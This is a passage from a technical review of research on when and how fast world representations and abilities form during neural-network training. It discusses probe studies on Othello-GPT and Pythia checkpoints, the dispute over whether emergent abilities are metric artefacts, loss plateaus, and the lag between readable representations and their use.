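For other kinds of world state, there is almost no evidence from the training checkpoints of web-trained models. No published study appears to have probed such a model for the coordinates of places, or for dates, over the course of training. Gurnee and Tegmark probed only finished models, as did Godey and colleagues. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found that probes can recover the positions of objects described in a text, but they did not report when in training this becomes possible.

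Even less is known about situations that change, such as a story in which someone moves an object from one box to another. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), earlier research had not examined how models handle such changes internally, except in toy models. The thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found offer little guidance here, because the contents of a box in a new story don't appear repeatedly in the training data. The model has to learn a procedure for updating them, as Jin and Rinard's network did for the robot.

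A study of places could use Pythia's public checkpoints and Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places, without training new models. Counting how often each place appears in the training text before each checkpoint would show whether a model's representation of map coordinates also depends more on that count than on the training step.

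## Is the change sudden or gradual?

Saved checkpoints can show roughly when a network learned something, but how quickly it learned is harder to establish. A change might be called sudden because the loss drops sharply after a long plateau, because accuracy on a task jumps from near zero to near perfect, or because the representation itself changes within a short stretch of training. Any of these can happen without the other two, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

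### From single squares to whole boards

The choice of score alone can make steady progress look sudden. If a probe reads each square of a board correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 64 squares right with probability *p*⁶⁴.

| Squares correct | Wrong squares per board | Whole boards correct |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | practically 0% |
| 90% | 6.4 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 3.2 | 4% |
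| 99% | 0.64 | 53% |
| 99.5% | 0.32 | 73% |
| 99.9% | 0.064 | 94% |

A nonlinear probe on an untrained Othello network gets about 75% of squares right. Raising that accuracy to 90% removes more than half of the errors, but the whole-board score stays close to zero. It rises mostly after per-square accuracy passes 95%, when few squares are still wrong.

Real mistakes are not always independent. *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) tests systems that read chess positions from images. One system got 99.57% of squares right. The formula predicts that such a system would get 76% of whole boards right, and it got 76.6%. A second system, Chesscog, got 99.77% of squares right. The formula predicts 86% of boards for that accuracy, but Chesscog got 93.9% because its mistakes tended to fall on the same few boards. Such clustering raises the whole-board score, but the curve still has a steep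 part.

The chess benchmark by Walker and Lyons has an even stricter main score. A prediction counts only if the model gets all 75 labels right, which cover the 64 squares and 11 other items such as castling rights and move counters. If errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy on each label would get only 47% of states entirely right. Walker and Lyons also report partial scores, which would show earlier progress. Rescaling a score against a floor, as Garg does, doesn't make gradual progress look sudden, because it stretches the whole curve evenly.

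### Are emergent abilities a product of the metric?

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about large language models. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric.

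Their argument starts from the observation that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss per token for a model with *N* weights is (*N*/*c*)^*α*, with *α* negative, the model gives the correct token a probability of

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*)

If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets an entire answer of *L* tokens right with a probability of about *p*^*L*. For a five-digit answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls only from 2.5 to 0.5.

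Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance. The earlier tests had been too small to detect such low accuracy.

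On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option highest. Researchers also created a jump on purpose by their choice of metric for a family of image-compressing networks. The networks' error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

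Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities. They compared finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model, but the arithmetic also applies to training time.

Even a per-square probe score contains a threshold, because the probe's answer is the state with the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the share of cases above a fixed threshold can change sharply even if a hidden score rises smoothly. Averaging over squares smooths the curve only if the squares cross the threshold at different times. The probe's loss has no such threshold, and neither does R² for a quantity such as latitude.

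### Replies to the metric argument

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the idea that a change of metric made the jumps disappear, because performance still changes abruptly on tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence on BIG-Bench, which divides the total gain by the typical gain from one model size to the next. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the score rises 70 points in the last step.

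In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved from the beginning of training. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems), all three models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2.

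For the exam questions, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous measure, and it stayed flat until the same point. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, began to improve earlier, though Du and colleagues argue that it can improve without any gain in the ability. After that point, scores climbed gradually, so only the onset was sudden.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Other researchers have found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and inside networks. The survey treats it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

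### Inside a loss plateau

Loss is continuous, so a sudden fall in it cannot come from scoring with a threshold. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied such falls in very small transformers. In their main task, the network receives 16 numbers and must copy the first, then give the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17. From 5, 14, 9, it should produce 5, 2, 6. Every update used new examples, so the network could not improve by memorising them.

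The loss stayed nearly flat at first, then dropped abruptly to its lowest level. During the plateau, the network could already copy the first number, the easy part of the task. It mostly repeated itself on the rest, and within about 50 updates, roughly 80% of its outputs were identical to the one that followed. Its activations at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

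Gopalani and Hu then measured how much of the network's attention went to the numbers needed for each sum. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the increase came while the loss was barely moving. Repetition and the similarity between activations fell over the same period. Although the loss fell suddenly, these changes inside the network were gradual.

Researchers confirmed the role of attention by intervening during training. Multiplying attention to the right numbers by ten shortened the plateau and limited the peak similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. When they gave a new network the attention weights from a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Giving it the trained embeddings or the trained feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, had no such effect.

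These networks had no hidden world to represent, since the input contained every number they needed, but a similar pattern appeared in other networks. Jin and Rinard's robot network wrote repetitive programs early in training, and Park's angle network grouped nearby cities during a plateau. It is unknown whether slow-forming attention caused those effects too.

Gopalani and Hu also found nearly parallel activations early in the training of web-trained models. In four Pythia models, the similarity between activations started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few updates. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from 0.93 at update 150 to 0.43 at update 600. No checkpoint is available between those two, so the fall could have taken anywhere from a few updates to 450.

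### A break in generated text

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report a jump that does not appear in the loss. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights from five random starting points to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. At each checkpoint they generated text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

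Between steps 230 and 250, several statistics of the generated text changed direction together. The variety of incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply, while the average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. But elsewhere the paper links the same change to step 350.

The main statistic also changes for a simple mathematical reason. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words and calculated the variance of the number of correct words divided by its mean. A value of 1 is what random, independent events would give if there were no upper limit on their number. The value for correct words fell from about 1 to below 1, while the value for incorrect words did the opposite. But a window holds only 21 words. If each is correct independently with probability *p*, the values are

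correct words: 21*p*(1 − *p*) / 21*p* = 1 − *p*

incorrect words: 21*p*(1 − *p*) / 21(1 − *p*) = *p*

The two values swap places as *p* rises, even if it rises slowly. This does not explain the sharp kink near step 240. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the whole-board problem applies here too. The result is therefore weak evidence for a sudden change in behaviour. It provides no evidence about representations, because Hong and Hong did not probe the activations.

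### Stages in the shape of the loss

The way a network's weights produce its predictions can also change without this being visible in the loss. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes with the local learning coefficient, which measures how much the weights can change before the loss rises noticeably.

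Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*². The loss stays below 0.0001 while *w* is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is *w*⁴, that range is ten times as wide. In general, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly as *ε*^*λ*, where *λ* is the local learning coefficient. The coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, and a lower value means the weights can vary more while the loss stays close to its minimum.

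Hoogland and colleagues tracked this coefficient in a language model with about 3 million weights and divided training into five stages at the points where the curve levelled off. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer sequences. Over the next two stages, it developed a mechanism that continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Training from other random starting points gave similar stages.

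This method places stage boundaries where the curve levels off, so the change within a stage can be slow. Hoogland and colleagues expect the change to be more gradual in larger models. The coefficient also does not show what a network has learned, so it cannot by itself detect a world representation. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have so far matched these transitions to known events only after training and have not predicted one.

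### Many small jumps can make a smooth curve

A network's average score can rise smoothly even if it learns each fact suddenly. If a network learns 100 facts, each in an instant but at evenly spaced times, its average score rises smoothly by one point per fact. Web-trained models may behave this way, because Merullo and colleagues found good linear maps at a certain level of exposure, and some relations reach that level long before others.

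*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for finding such jumps. The method tracks the loss on each example and divides every change in loss among different directions of movement in the network's weights. It then groups examples whose loss changed along the same direction at similar times.

One study measured a transformer's loss every 20 updates as it learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the sums that required carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. When the loss was divided by direction in parameter space, they made up 97% of one group. About 36% of the groups had their fastest acceleration after update 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. A model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for grammatical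 constructions.

These results probably overstate how abrupt the learning was. The formula places a breakthrough at the point of greatest acceleration, which even a gradual curve has. A sharp change along one direction can also be offset by another, leaving the model's predictions unchanged. In the Wikipedia model, some groups moved in opposite ways along the same direction.

A model's performance can also change sharply while its components change gradually. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads slowly learned to continue repeated phrases. Together, these heads produced a sharp change in performance, although no single component changed abruptly.

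### Checkpoint spacing and random starts

Researchers cannot see how quickly something changed between two checkpoints. *The Ignition Index* (2026) reports that a probe-based score in Pythia-410M rose sharply at update 256, but the previous checkpoint was at update 128, so the rise may have taken up to 128 updates. The gaps between the paper's 19 checkpoints mostly double each time, and the last gap is 79,000 updates, so even a very slow change near the end of training would look like one jump.

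Many studies space their checkpoints unevenly to save storage. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes a schedule with a checkpoint every 50 updates up to update 1,000, then every 500 up to 5,000. A change that takes 400 updates would look gradual in the first part but could look sudden in the second, where it could fall between two checkpoints.

Averaging over training runs can make a sudden change look gradual. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100%, but at different times, their average rises in ten small steps. Reporting the median instead can create an apparent jump. If the share of successful runs grows from 40% to 60%, the median goes from failure to success, although the chance of success has risen by only 20 points.

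In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that succeeded and one that failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped, while the average rose more smoothly.

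The split is also evidence against part of the metric argument, because it remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They found a similar split when they randomized the weights of the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained the model 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies scored near 0% and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The copies near 0% had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Every copy learned the format when exam questions made up more than 20% of the data.

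### Do world representations appear suddenly?

Some reported transitions do not concern training time. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a "sharp phase transition" between the layers of a puzzle-solving network. When Li and colleagues asked when Othello-GPT represents a square's state, they meant how far into a game. Hazineh and colleagues did test their Othello models regularly during training, on 29,500 predictions, but they measured the share of predicted moves that were legal, which would not show how quickly the board representation formed.

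The accuracy of Jin and Rinard's robot network jumped from 25% to over 90% late in training, but a small improvement per instruction could explain much of the jump. If a program needed eight correct instructions and errors were independent, accuracy per instruction would only have to rise from 84% to 99%. The probe scores rose steadily, which fits a gradual change in the representation better than a sudden one.

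Park's city maps formed around the time of a real drop in loss, but six checkpoints per network are too few to show whether the maps formed as abruptly as the loss fell.

The fractal that Shai and colleagues found is clearer evidence of gradual change, because it sharpened over successive checkpoints and the probe's error was a continuous score. However, this evidence comes from a very small world.

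In web-trained models, Reblitz-Richardson's closely spaced measurements show probe accuracy on moral meaning in context rising gradually, but moral meaning is not a world state. Merullo and colleagues studied relations that are closer to facts about the world, but their checkpoints were 63 billion to 1 trillion tokens apart, so a map for one relation could have formed abruptly or slowly between checkpoints. Their exposure threshold does not show how fast a map forms either.

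## Does the representation form before the model can use it?

A representation can form quickly without forming before the ability it supports. In Jin and Rinard's robot network, the two improved together, while Park's city maps settled before the answers stopped improving. Other experiments report a clearer lead for the representation, but several score the probe and the model differently.

### Three possible orders

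If the representation forms before the model can use it, a probe will score higher on the model than on an untrained network while the model's accuracy is still at chance, and accuracy will rise later. If the representation and the ability to use it develop together, the probe's score and the model's accuracy will rise above these baselines at about the same checkpoint.

A network could also perform well before the representation forms, because it can start with a shortcut such as copying popular replies from human games. Its accuracy on familiar inputs would then rise while the probe's accuracy stayed at baseline. On unfamiliar inputs, the network's accuracy would stay low until the probe's accuracy improved.

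A badly chosen probe can falsely show this last pattern. When Garg retested the fully trained Othello-GPT, its top prediction was a legal move in 99.94% of positions, but a linear probe for black, white and empty read only 74.5% of squares correctly. Anyone who tracked only that probe during training would have concluded that the network learned legal play without representing the board.

Scoring the probe by digit and the model by whole answer causes the opposite mistake, making the probe seem far ahead even when both are equally accurate.

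### Readable answers on eight tasks

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and addition. Billa saved more than 200 checkpoints for most models, one every 100 updates at first. At each checkpoint, Billa used a linear probe for each task to predict the correct next token of the answer from the final layer's activations. A task counted as learned once the model got at least half of the answers right at three checkpoints in a row.

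On all eight tasks and in all five model sizes that Billa probed, the probe could decode correct answer tokens before the model had learned the task. The table shows some results for the smallest model (405,000 weights) at the last checkpoint before it learned each task.

| Task | Whole answers the model got right | Answer tokens the probe got right |
|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0% | 81% |
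| Sorting five digits | 34% | 98% |
| Odd or even number of 1s in six bits | 49% | 87% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% |
| Multiplying a one-digit by a two-digit number | 44% | 76% |

Some of these gaps come from the scoring. If errors are independent, 75% accuracy per digit means getting 56% of two-digit sums and 42% of three-digit sums entirely right, so the addition probe may be hardly better than the model. The odd-or-even task has a similar problem because the model spells out "ODD" or "EVEN" one letter at a time. A probe that can see the earlier letters could guess the first letter at random, complete the word from there, and get six out of seven letters right on average, or 86%.

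Sorting is better evidence. A probe with 98% accuracy per digit would get about 90% of five-digit answers right, but the model got only 34%. Copying also shows a gap, since a probe with 81% accuracy per digit would get about 35% of answers right and the model got none.

A probe is also trained, so it might compute the answer from the input without using anything the network has learned. Billa notes that probes can score well even on an untrained network when a task has few possible answers. But for sorting, addition and multiplication, the probe improved 3 to 11 times more during training in the smallest model's deeper layer than in its shallower one. This suggests the network had learned to compute at least part of the answer.

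The comparison doesn't show how many updates pass between the representation forming and the model using it, because the published scores come from one checkpoint per task and model. Which appears to come first also depends on how behaviour is measured. When the log-probability of the correct answer had completed half of its total rise, accuracy was usually between 0% and 15%. Accuracy took 3 to 15 times as much training to reach 50%.

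Billa does report a lead of about 49,000 updates in Pythia-2.8B, but for a different measure, an estimate of the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. This is similar to the measure Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked. On a set of logical ordering problems, the number reached its minimum at update 32 and recovered by update 1,000. The model solved none of the problems through update 10,000 and 24% at update 50,000.

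The same early fall and recovery occurred on every benchmark tested, so it would precede any ability that the model learned late. The pattern also does not show what the activations represent. To test whether the fall matters, Billa froze one layer of the smallest model during the first 1,000 updates, but the effect on learning varied with the random starting weights.

### Hidden capabilities in image generators

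In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) got their evidence by changing a network's inputs and activations instead of reading them with a probe. They trained diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, on 32 × 32 pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle.

The researchers plotted each model's progress in a "concept space", with accuracy on colour along one axis and on size along the other. Models learned a property sooner when it made a larger difference to the images, for example when the red and blue were further apart. If size made the larger difference, a model asked for a small blue circle first drew small red ones. Its path through concept space later turned sharply towards the correct combination.

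At checkpoints along the way, they compared ordinary prompts with two ways of pushing the model harder. The first, which they call overprompting, made the colour in the prompt more extreme, for example a more saturated blue than any in training. The second changed the internal vector *h* that represents the prompt:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *h*_blue − *β* · *h*_large

Here *h*_blue and *h*_large are the parts of *h* that represent blue and large, and *α* and *β* set the strength of the change.

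With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded nearly every time after about 8,000 updates, and the others never succeeded reliably. Both interventions worked in all five runs from about 6,000 updates. In the runs that eventually succeeded with ordinary prompts, the interventions therefore worked about 2,000 updates earlier than the prompts did, which is a tenth of the training run.

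Park and colleagues tried four values each of *α* and *β* and reported the best result from five strengths of overprompting, but they tried the ordinary prompt only one way. The extra tries could inflate the interventions' scores, but neither intervention worked much before 6,000 updates. Classifier-free guidance, a standard way of making a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, also helped only after the sharp turn, so stronger prompting was not enough until the network had changed.

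A more modest explanation for the lead is that the network may have responded too weakly to colour, and a stronger signal raised its response to the required level. That would still be a hidden capability in the practical sense, but it would not require the network to have a complete concept of "small and blue" that it had yet to use.

In another test, the researchers took the part of the network that processes the prompt from the final checkpoint and put it into earlier ones. In some runs, ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same time as the interventions, which suggests that this part had caused the delay. In other runs they did not, so slow learning in this part cannot explain every case.

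The team found a similar gap with photographs of faces. They trained a model without pictures of women in hats, and after 2 million updates it still had not learned to produce them from ordinary prompts. Interventions began to work after about 500,000 updates. These models generate images rather than predict the next item in a sequence, so the results show that such a lag can happen, but not how common it is in sequence models.

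### The output layer has to learn too

In a language model, information can be present before the output layer has learned to read it. The output layer stores a vector *w* for each token. It multiplies this by the final activation vector *h* to get the token's score:

score = *h* · *w*

The model chooses between "are" and "is" by comparing *h* · *w*_are with *h* · *w*_is. Suppose the first number in *h* is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. A linear probe can then read whether the subject is plural, but if *w*_are and *w*_is have the same first number, the first number in *h* adds equally to both scores and doesn't affect the choice. The model starts to use the information when training makes the first numbers of *w*_are and *w*_is different, or moves the information in *h* to a direction in which the two vectors already differ.

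He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, looked for this lag in Pythia checkpoints. In their simplest task, the model had to continue phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" with the right form of the verb. They also used a linear probe to predict from the final activations whether the subject was singular or plural. Both tests had two possible answers, so chance was 50% for each. The table gives three results for Pythia-6.9B.

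| Task | Probe, untrained | Probe, update 512 | Model, update 512 | Probe, update 2,000 | Model, update 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a short phrase | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Verb after a phrase with a second noun, more varied | 43% | 95% | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 85% | 90% |

On both verb tasks, the probe was nearly perfect while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the next checkpoint compared, at update 1,000, the model had begun to answer correctly, so the large gap appears at only one checkpoint. Update 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through Pythia's training, and a study whose first checkpoint was at update 2,000 would have missed most of the lag.

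The controls make it unlikely that the probe's accuracy on these two tasks came from the probe itself rather than from the model's representations. The probe was near chance on an untrained network, and probes fitted to shuffled labels scored below 56%. In a closely related test on the first task, probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers, were also near chance. The researchers kept prompts with the same main noun in the same part of the data split, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing nouns.

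For "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model improved together, and the model was slightly ahead by update 2,000. So at the same stage of training, the probe can be ahead of the model on one task and behind it on another, even within the same network.

He and colleagues also combined activations from one checkpoint with the output layer from another. On ordinary text, applying the output layer from update 1,000 to Pythia-1B's activations from update 256 made the correct next token about 4.5 times as probable, on average, as applying the output layer from update 256. The early activations therefore contained information that the early output layer could not yet use.

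Swapping output layers did not close the gap on the verb task. At update 512, even the best output layer from another intermediate checkpoint did no better than chance. The activations probably changed direction as the output layer developed, so one cannot attribute the whole lag to the output layer.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in how fast the output layer learned (slow, normal or fast). They compared how well a probe and the model predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to. The gap between the two closed by update 1,024 at the normal and fast settings, and by update 2,048 at the slow one. Models with faster output layers also had smaller gaps early in training, though all reached almost the same final loss. Each setting had only one training run, and token frequency is far simpler than a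 world state, but the result shows that the output layer's learning speed can affect the length of the lag.

This could also explain part of Billa's result, because those probes read the same final activations as the output layer, but each probe had to learn only one task while the output layer had to serve all eight. An Othello network must also turn the board into a set of legal moves before its output layer can use it, and any of the layers that do this could develop late.

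### Weak signals and a changing set of questions

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, found a much weaker lead in a model with 30 million weights that answers questions by running the same four layers repeatedly. Each question names a starting item and a chain of relations to follow, and there are 40 possible answers. One version of the model received the questions as symbols and another as English-like sentences.

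Lam-Muir probed the activations just before the answer, using questions that the model did not yet answer correctly. With symbols, a linear probe identified the right answer 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for an untrained model. With sentences, it was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an untrained model and 4.8% for a baseline that used only how common each answer was. These results suggest that the activations contain a little information about the answer, especially with symbols, but far too little to identify it reliably.

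The model may have made internal progress that its learning times don't show. With sentences, it needed 13,055 passes through its training questions to master chains of three relations, then only eight more to master chains of four. During the first stage, it never correctly answered more than 3 of the 40 test questions about four-relation chains. The model may have been building something useful for both lengths, but the longer chains may also have required only a small new step once it had learned the shorter ones.

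Lam-Muir planned to test whether the representation forms first by probing successive checkpoints, but found that the curve of probe scores would be misleading. Only questions that the model still got wrong qualified for the probe. As the model improved, questions dropped out, so a change in the score could come from the new mix of questions rather than the representation. Jin and Rinard's early probe scores were hard to interpret for a similar reason. They tested each checkpoint on programs it had written itself. Using the same questions at every checkpoint avoids the problem.

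### Early saturation

If a probe is almost perfect at the first checkpoint, its accuracy cannot show how the representation develops afterwards. In Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo-2 experiment, the probe for morally loaded words reached about 95% accuracy by update 4,000 and then barely changed for more than 30,000 updates.

Harder test sets leave more room for improvement, and the noise test from the same study can reveal differences that accuracy misses. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of a model on moral stories, plain moral statements or ordinary text. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three. The copy trained on moral statements tolerated less noise, averaging 5.6 compared with 6.9 and 7.4 for the others. But noise tolerance is a property of the probe and the activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

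### Information that is never used

Some information may remain unused even after training ends. In the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues' probe always identified whether the subject was singular or plural in phrases such as "The author that admires the senators", but the model chose the right verb only 75% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity also found that training a chess network to make its representation of the board easier to read improved its move prediction little or not at all.

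One way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see whether the model gets worse. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 by repeatedly deleting the directions from which a probe could read a property. They found that a high probe score did not predict how much the model depended on the property.

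In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed and intervened on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints from update 1,000 to update 143,000. For each of four kinds of prompt, Xun trained a linear probe to read a variable linked to the answer, then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the correct answer's score. Random directions of the same length served as a control.

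The probes were almost perfect from the first checkpoint in every model. The models' own answer scores improved much later. In the largest model, these scores separated correct from incorrect items at close to chance early in training, and ranked 91% of pairs correctly at the end. The edits had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 model-checkpoint combinations. They made answers worse in four early cases and better in one.

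Xun concludes that representations become readable before they affect behaviour, and never found the reverse order. But the probes were already near their maximum at the first checkpoint, so the reverse order could hardly have appeared. The study also lacked an untrained checkpoint to show how much of the probes' score came from the prompts. Only one edit helped in 48 tests, which is about as many as chance would produce at this threshold.

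The edits also had no clear effect at the end of training, when most of the models could answer well above chance. The finished models must have used some information to do this, so the test did not find the directions that mattered. Editing one direction in one layer may be too weak, or the probe may have found a copy of the information that the model doesn't use. Because the edits failed on the finished models, they can't show when the models began using a representation.

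### Interventions at every checkpoint

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) treats interventions as an important check on probes. Most studies apply them only to a finished network, which shows that the network uses the representation but doesn't show when it began to use it. To find out whether the representation forms before the network uses it, researchers would have to repeat the intervention throughout training.

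Othello-GPT would be a good place to start, because interventions on its board representation already work in the trained model. At each checkpoint, researchers could fit a new "mine, yours, empty" probe and change one disc in the represented board. They would then measure how much probability shifts from moves legal only on the original board to moves legal only on the altered one. Without an edit, the share of probability on legal moves would provide a continuous measure of behaviour.

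| Order | Probe on early checkpoints | Legal moves | Effect of editing the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board first, used later | Well above an untrained network | Few | None at first, then grows as legal play improves |
| Board and legal play together | Rises with legal play | Increase with the probe | Grows with both |
| Shortcut first | Near an untrained network | Many in familiar positions | None until the board forms |

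Researchers should test every checkpoint on the same positions, including some that never occur in the training games. They should keep the length of each edit in the same proportion to the length of the activations, and compare it with random edits of equal length. They would also need to try several layers, including early ones. Checkpoints should be closest together where legal play begins to improve. Several training runs with different starting weights would show whether those weights affect the order in which the representation and the model's use of it appear.

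An edit to the board early in training might fail only because the output layer cannot yet read the result. Researchers could check for this by probing the layer before it for legal moves. If the edit changes the probe's predictions but not the model's, the earlier layers already use the board, but the output layer has not yet learned to read what they compute. If neither changes, the board is readable but the later layers do not yet use it.

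Researchers have already run parts of this test on language models. Zhou edited the representation of facts in a prompt at ten OLMo checkpoints, and Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much individual features affected grammatical choices at three checkpoints. Neither experiment involved a world state that the model had to infer. A test on public checkpoints should also begin by checking that their weights differ, because Xun found copies of Pythia-2.8B in which checkpoints with different labels contained identical weights.

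## Do findings from synthetic worlds hold for language models trained on web text?

Researchers can precisely test what Othello-GPT represents because they wrote the program that generated its games and can compute the correct board after every move. Language models learn from web text, which nobody designed for such tests and which differs from random Othello games in ways that could change which representations form.

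### How web text differs from a generated world

Random Othello games never break the rules. A network that represents the wrong board will eventually give high probability to an illegal move, and training will correct the error. Web text leaves out most facts and mixes accurate reports with mistakes, outdated claims and fiction. Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting all of these, so training may produce a representation of what people usually write about a subject, which isn't always true.

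Web text also covers the world far less evenly than synthetic data does, so an average probe score can hide that a model represents Paris well and a small town hardly at all.

Othello-GPT's training games all use one board and one set of rules, so every game helps train the same representation. *MetaOthello* showed that a network can use much of the same board representation for two rule sets. Web text describes countless situations, many of them invented. Most of these situations appear in only one document, so a model needs a general procedure for representing new ones as it processes the text.

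The moves of an Othello game determine the contents of every square, but a story may mention that a woman came home and put down her keys without naming the room. Even the best possible reader can then only assign probabilities to the rooms, like the ideal observer in Shai and colleagues' hidden Markov models. Researchers can calculate the correct probabilities for those models but not for an ordinary story, so there is no exact target for training a probe on stories.

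### Coverage, variety and timing

Of the main findings from synthetic worlds, the benefit of coverage has the most support in language models. Merullo and colleagues' results for common facts and Godey and colleagues' results for frequently mentioned countries both suggest this benefit, although neither team varied the training text.

Walker and Lyons tested uneven coverage under controlled conditions, although their models trained only on chess and had at most 43 million weights. They trained the models on human games to give the exact position after every move, then tested them on unseen human games and on random games cut to the same lengths. The largest model of each of four network designs got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions entirely right in human games and 96.6% to 99.0% in random games. The share of wrong positions was more than ten times higher in the random games.

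Full-length random games were harder still. The best model got about 80% of positions right, and one design's accuracy fell from 98.7% on the shortened games to 61.2%. A language model could have a similar weakness that goes unnoticed if researchers test it only on the kinds of text common in its training data.

Park's finding that varied tasks make representations more alike is harder to test, because web text isn't divided into tasks that a researcher can add or remove. Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision models did not isolate the effect of tasks.

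*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* cites earlier work in which training on code significantly improved language models' ability to follow changing situations. Code may provide useful practice because programs repeatedly change the values of named variables. But the improvement was in the models' answers, and code differs from ordinary text in much more than variety, so the result doesn't show that models trained on more tasks form more similar representations.

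It is also unknown whether a language model's map of places settles early in training, as Park's city maps did. The frequency thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found suggest it may not settle all at once.

### Pretrained models learning Othello

Yuan and Søgaard trained each of seven language-model designs on Othello twice, once from random weights and once from weights already trained on language. If language training had taught the models a general way to track a hidden state, the pretrained versions should have needed fewer training games.

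The table shows how often the models' top prediction was an illegal move, averaged over the seven designs.

| Training games | Started from random weights | Started from language-trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 human | 27.8% | 37.8% |
| 20,000 human | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| All human games | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| 2,000 random | 53.6% | 63.7% |
| 20,000 random | 31.2% | 34.6% |
| 200,000 random | 17.1% | 28.1% |
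| 2 million random | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| All random games | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Pretraining raised the error rate in 38 of 49 comparisons, excluding the last row, where every model was nearly perfect. Mistral was the main exception. With 2,000 random games, its error rate was 33.8% with pretraining and 48.2% without.

Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge from language tasks may interfere with learning the structure of the game. Alternatively, the models may have been unable to apply that knowledge, because each move was one of 60 tokens standing for squares and nothing in the input identified the sequence as a game of Othello.

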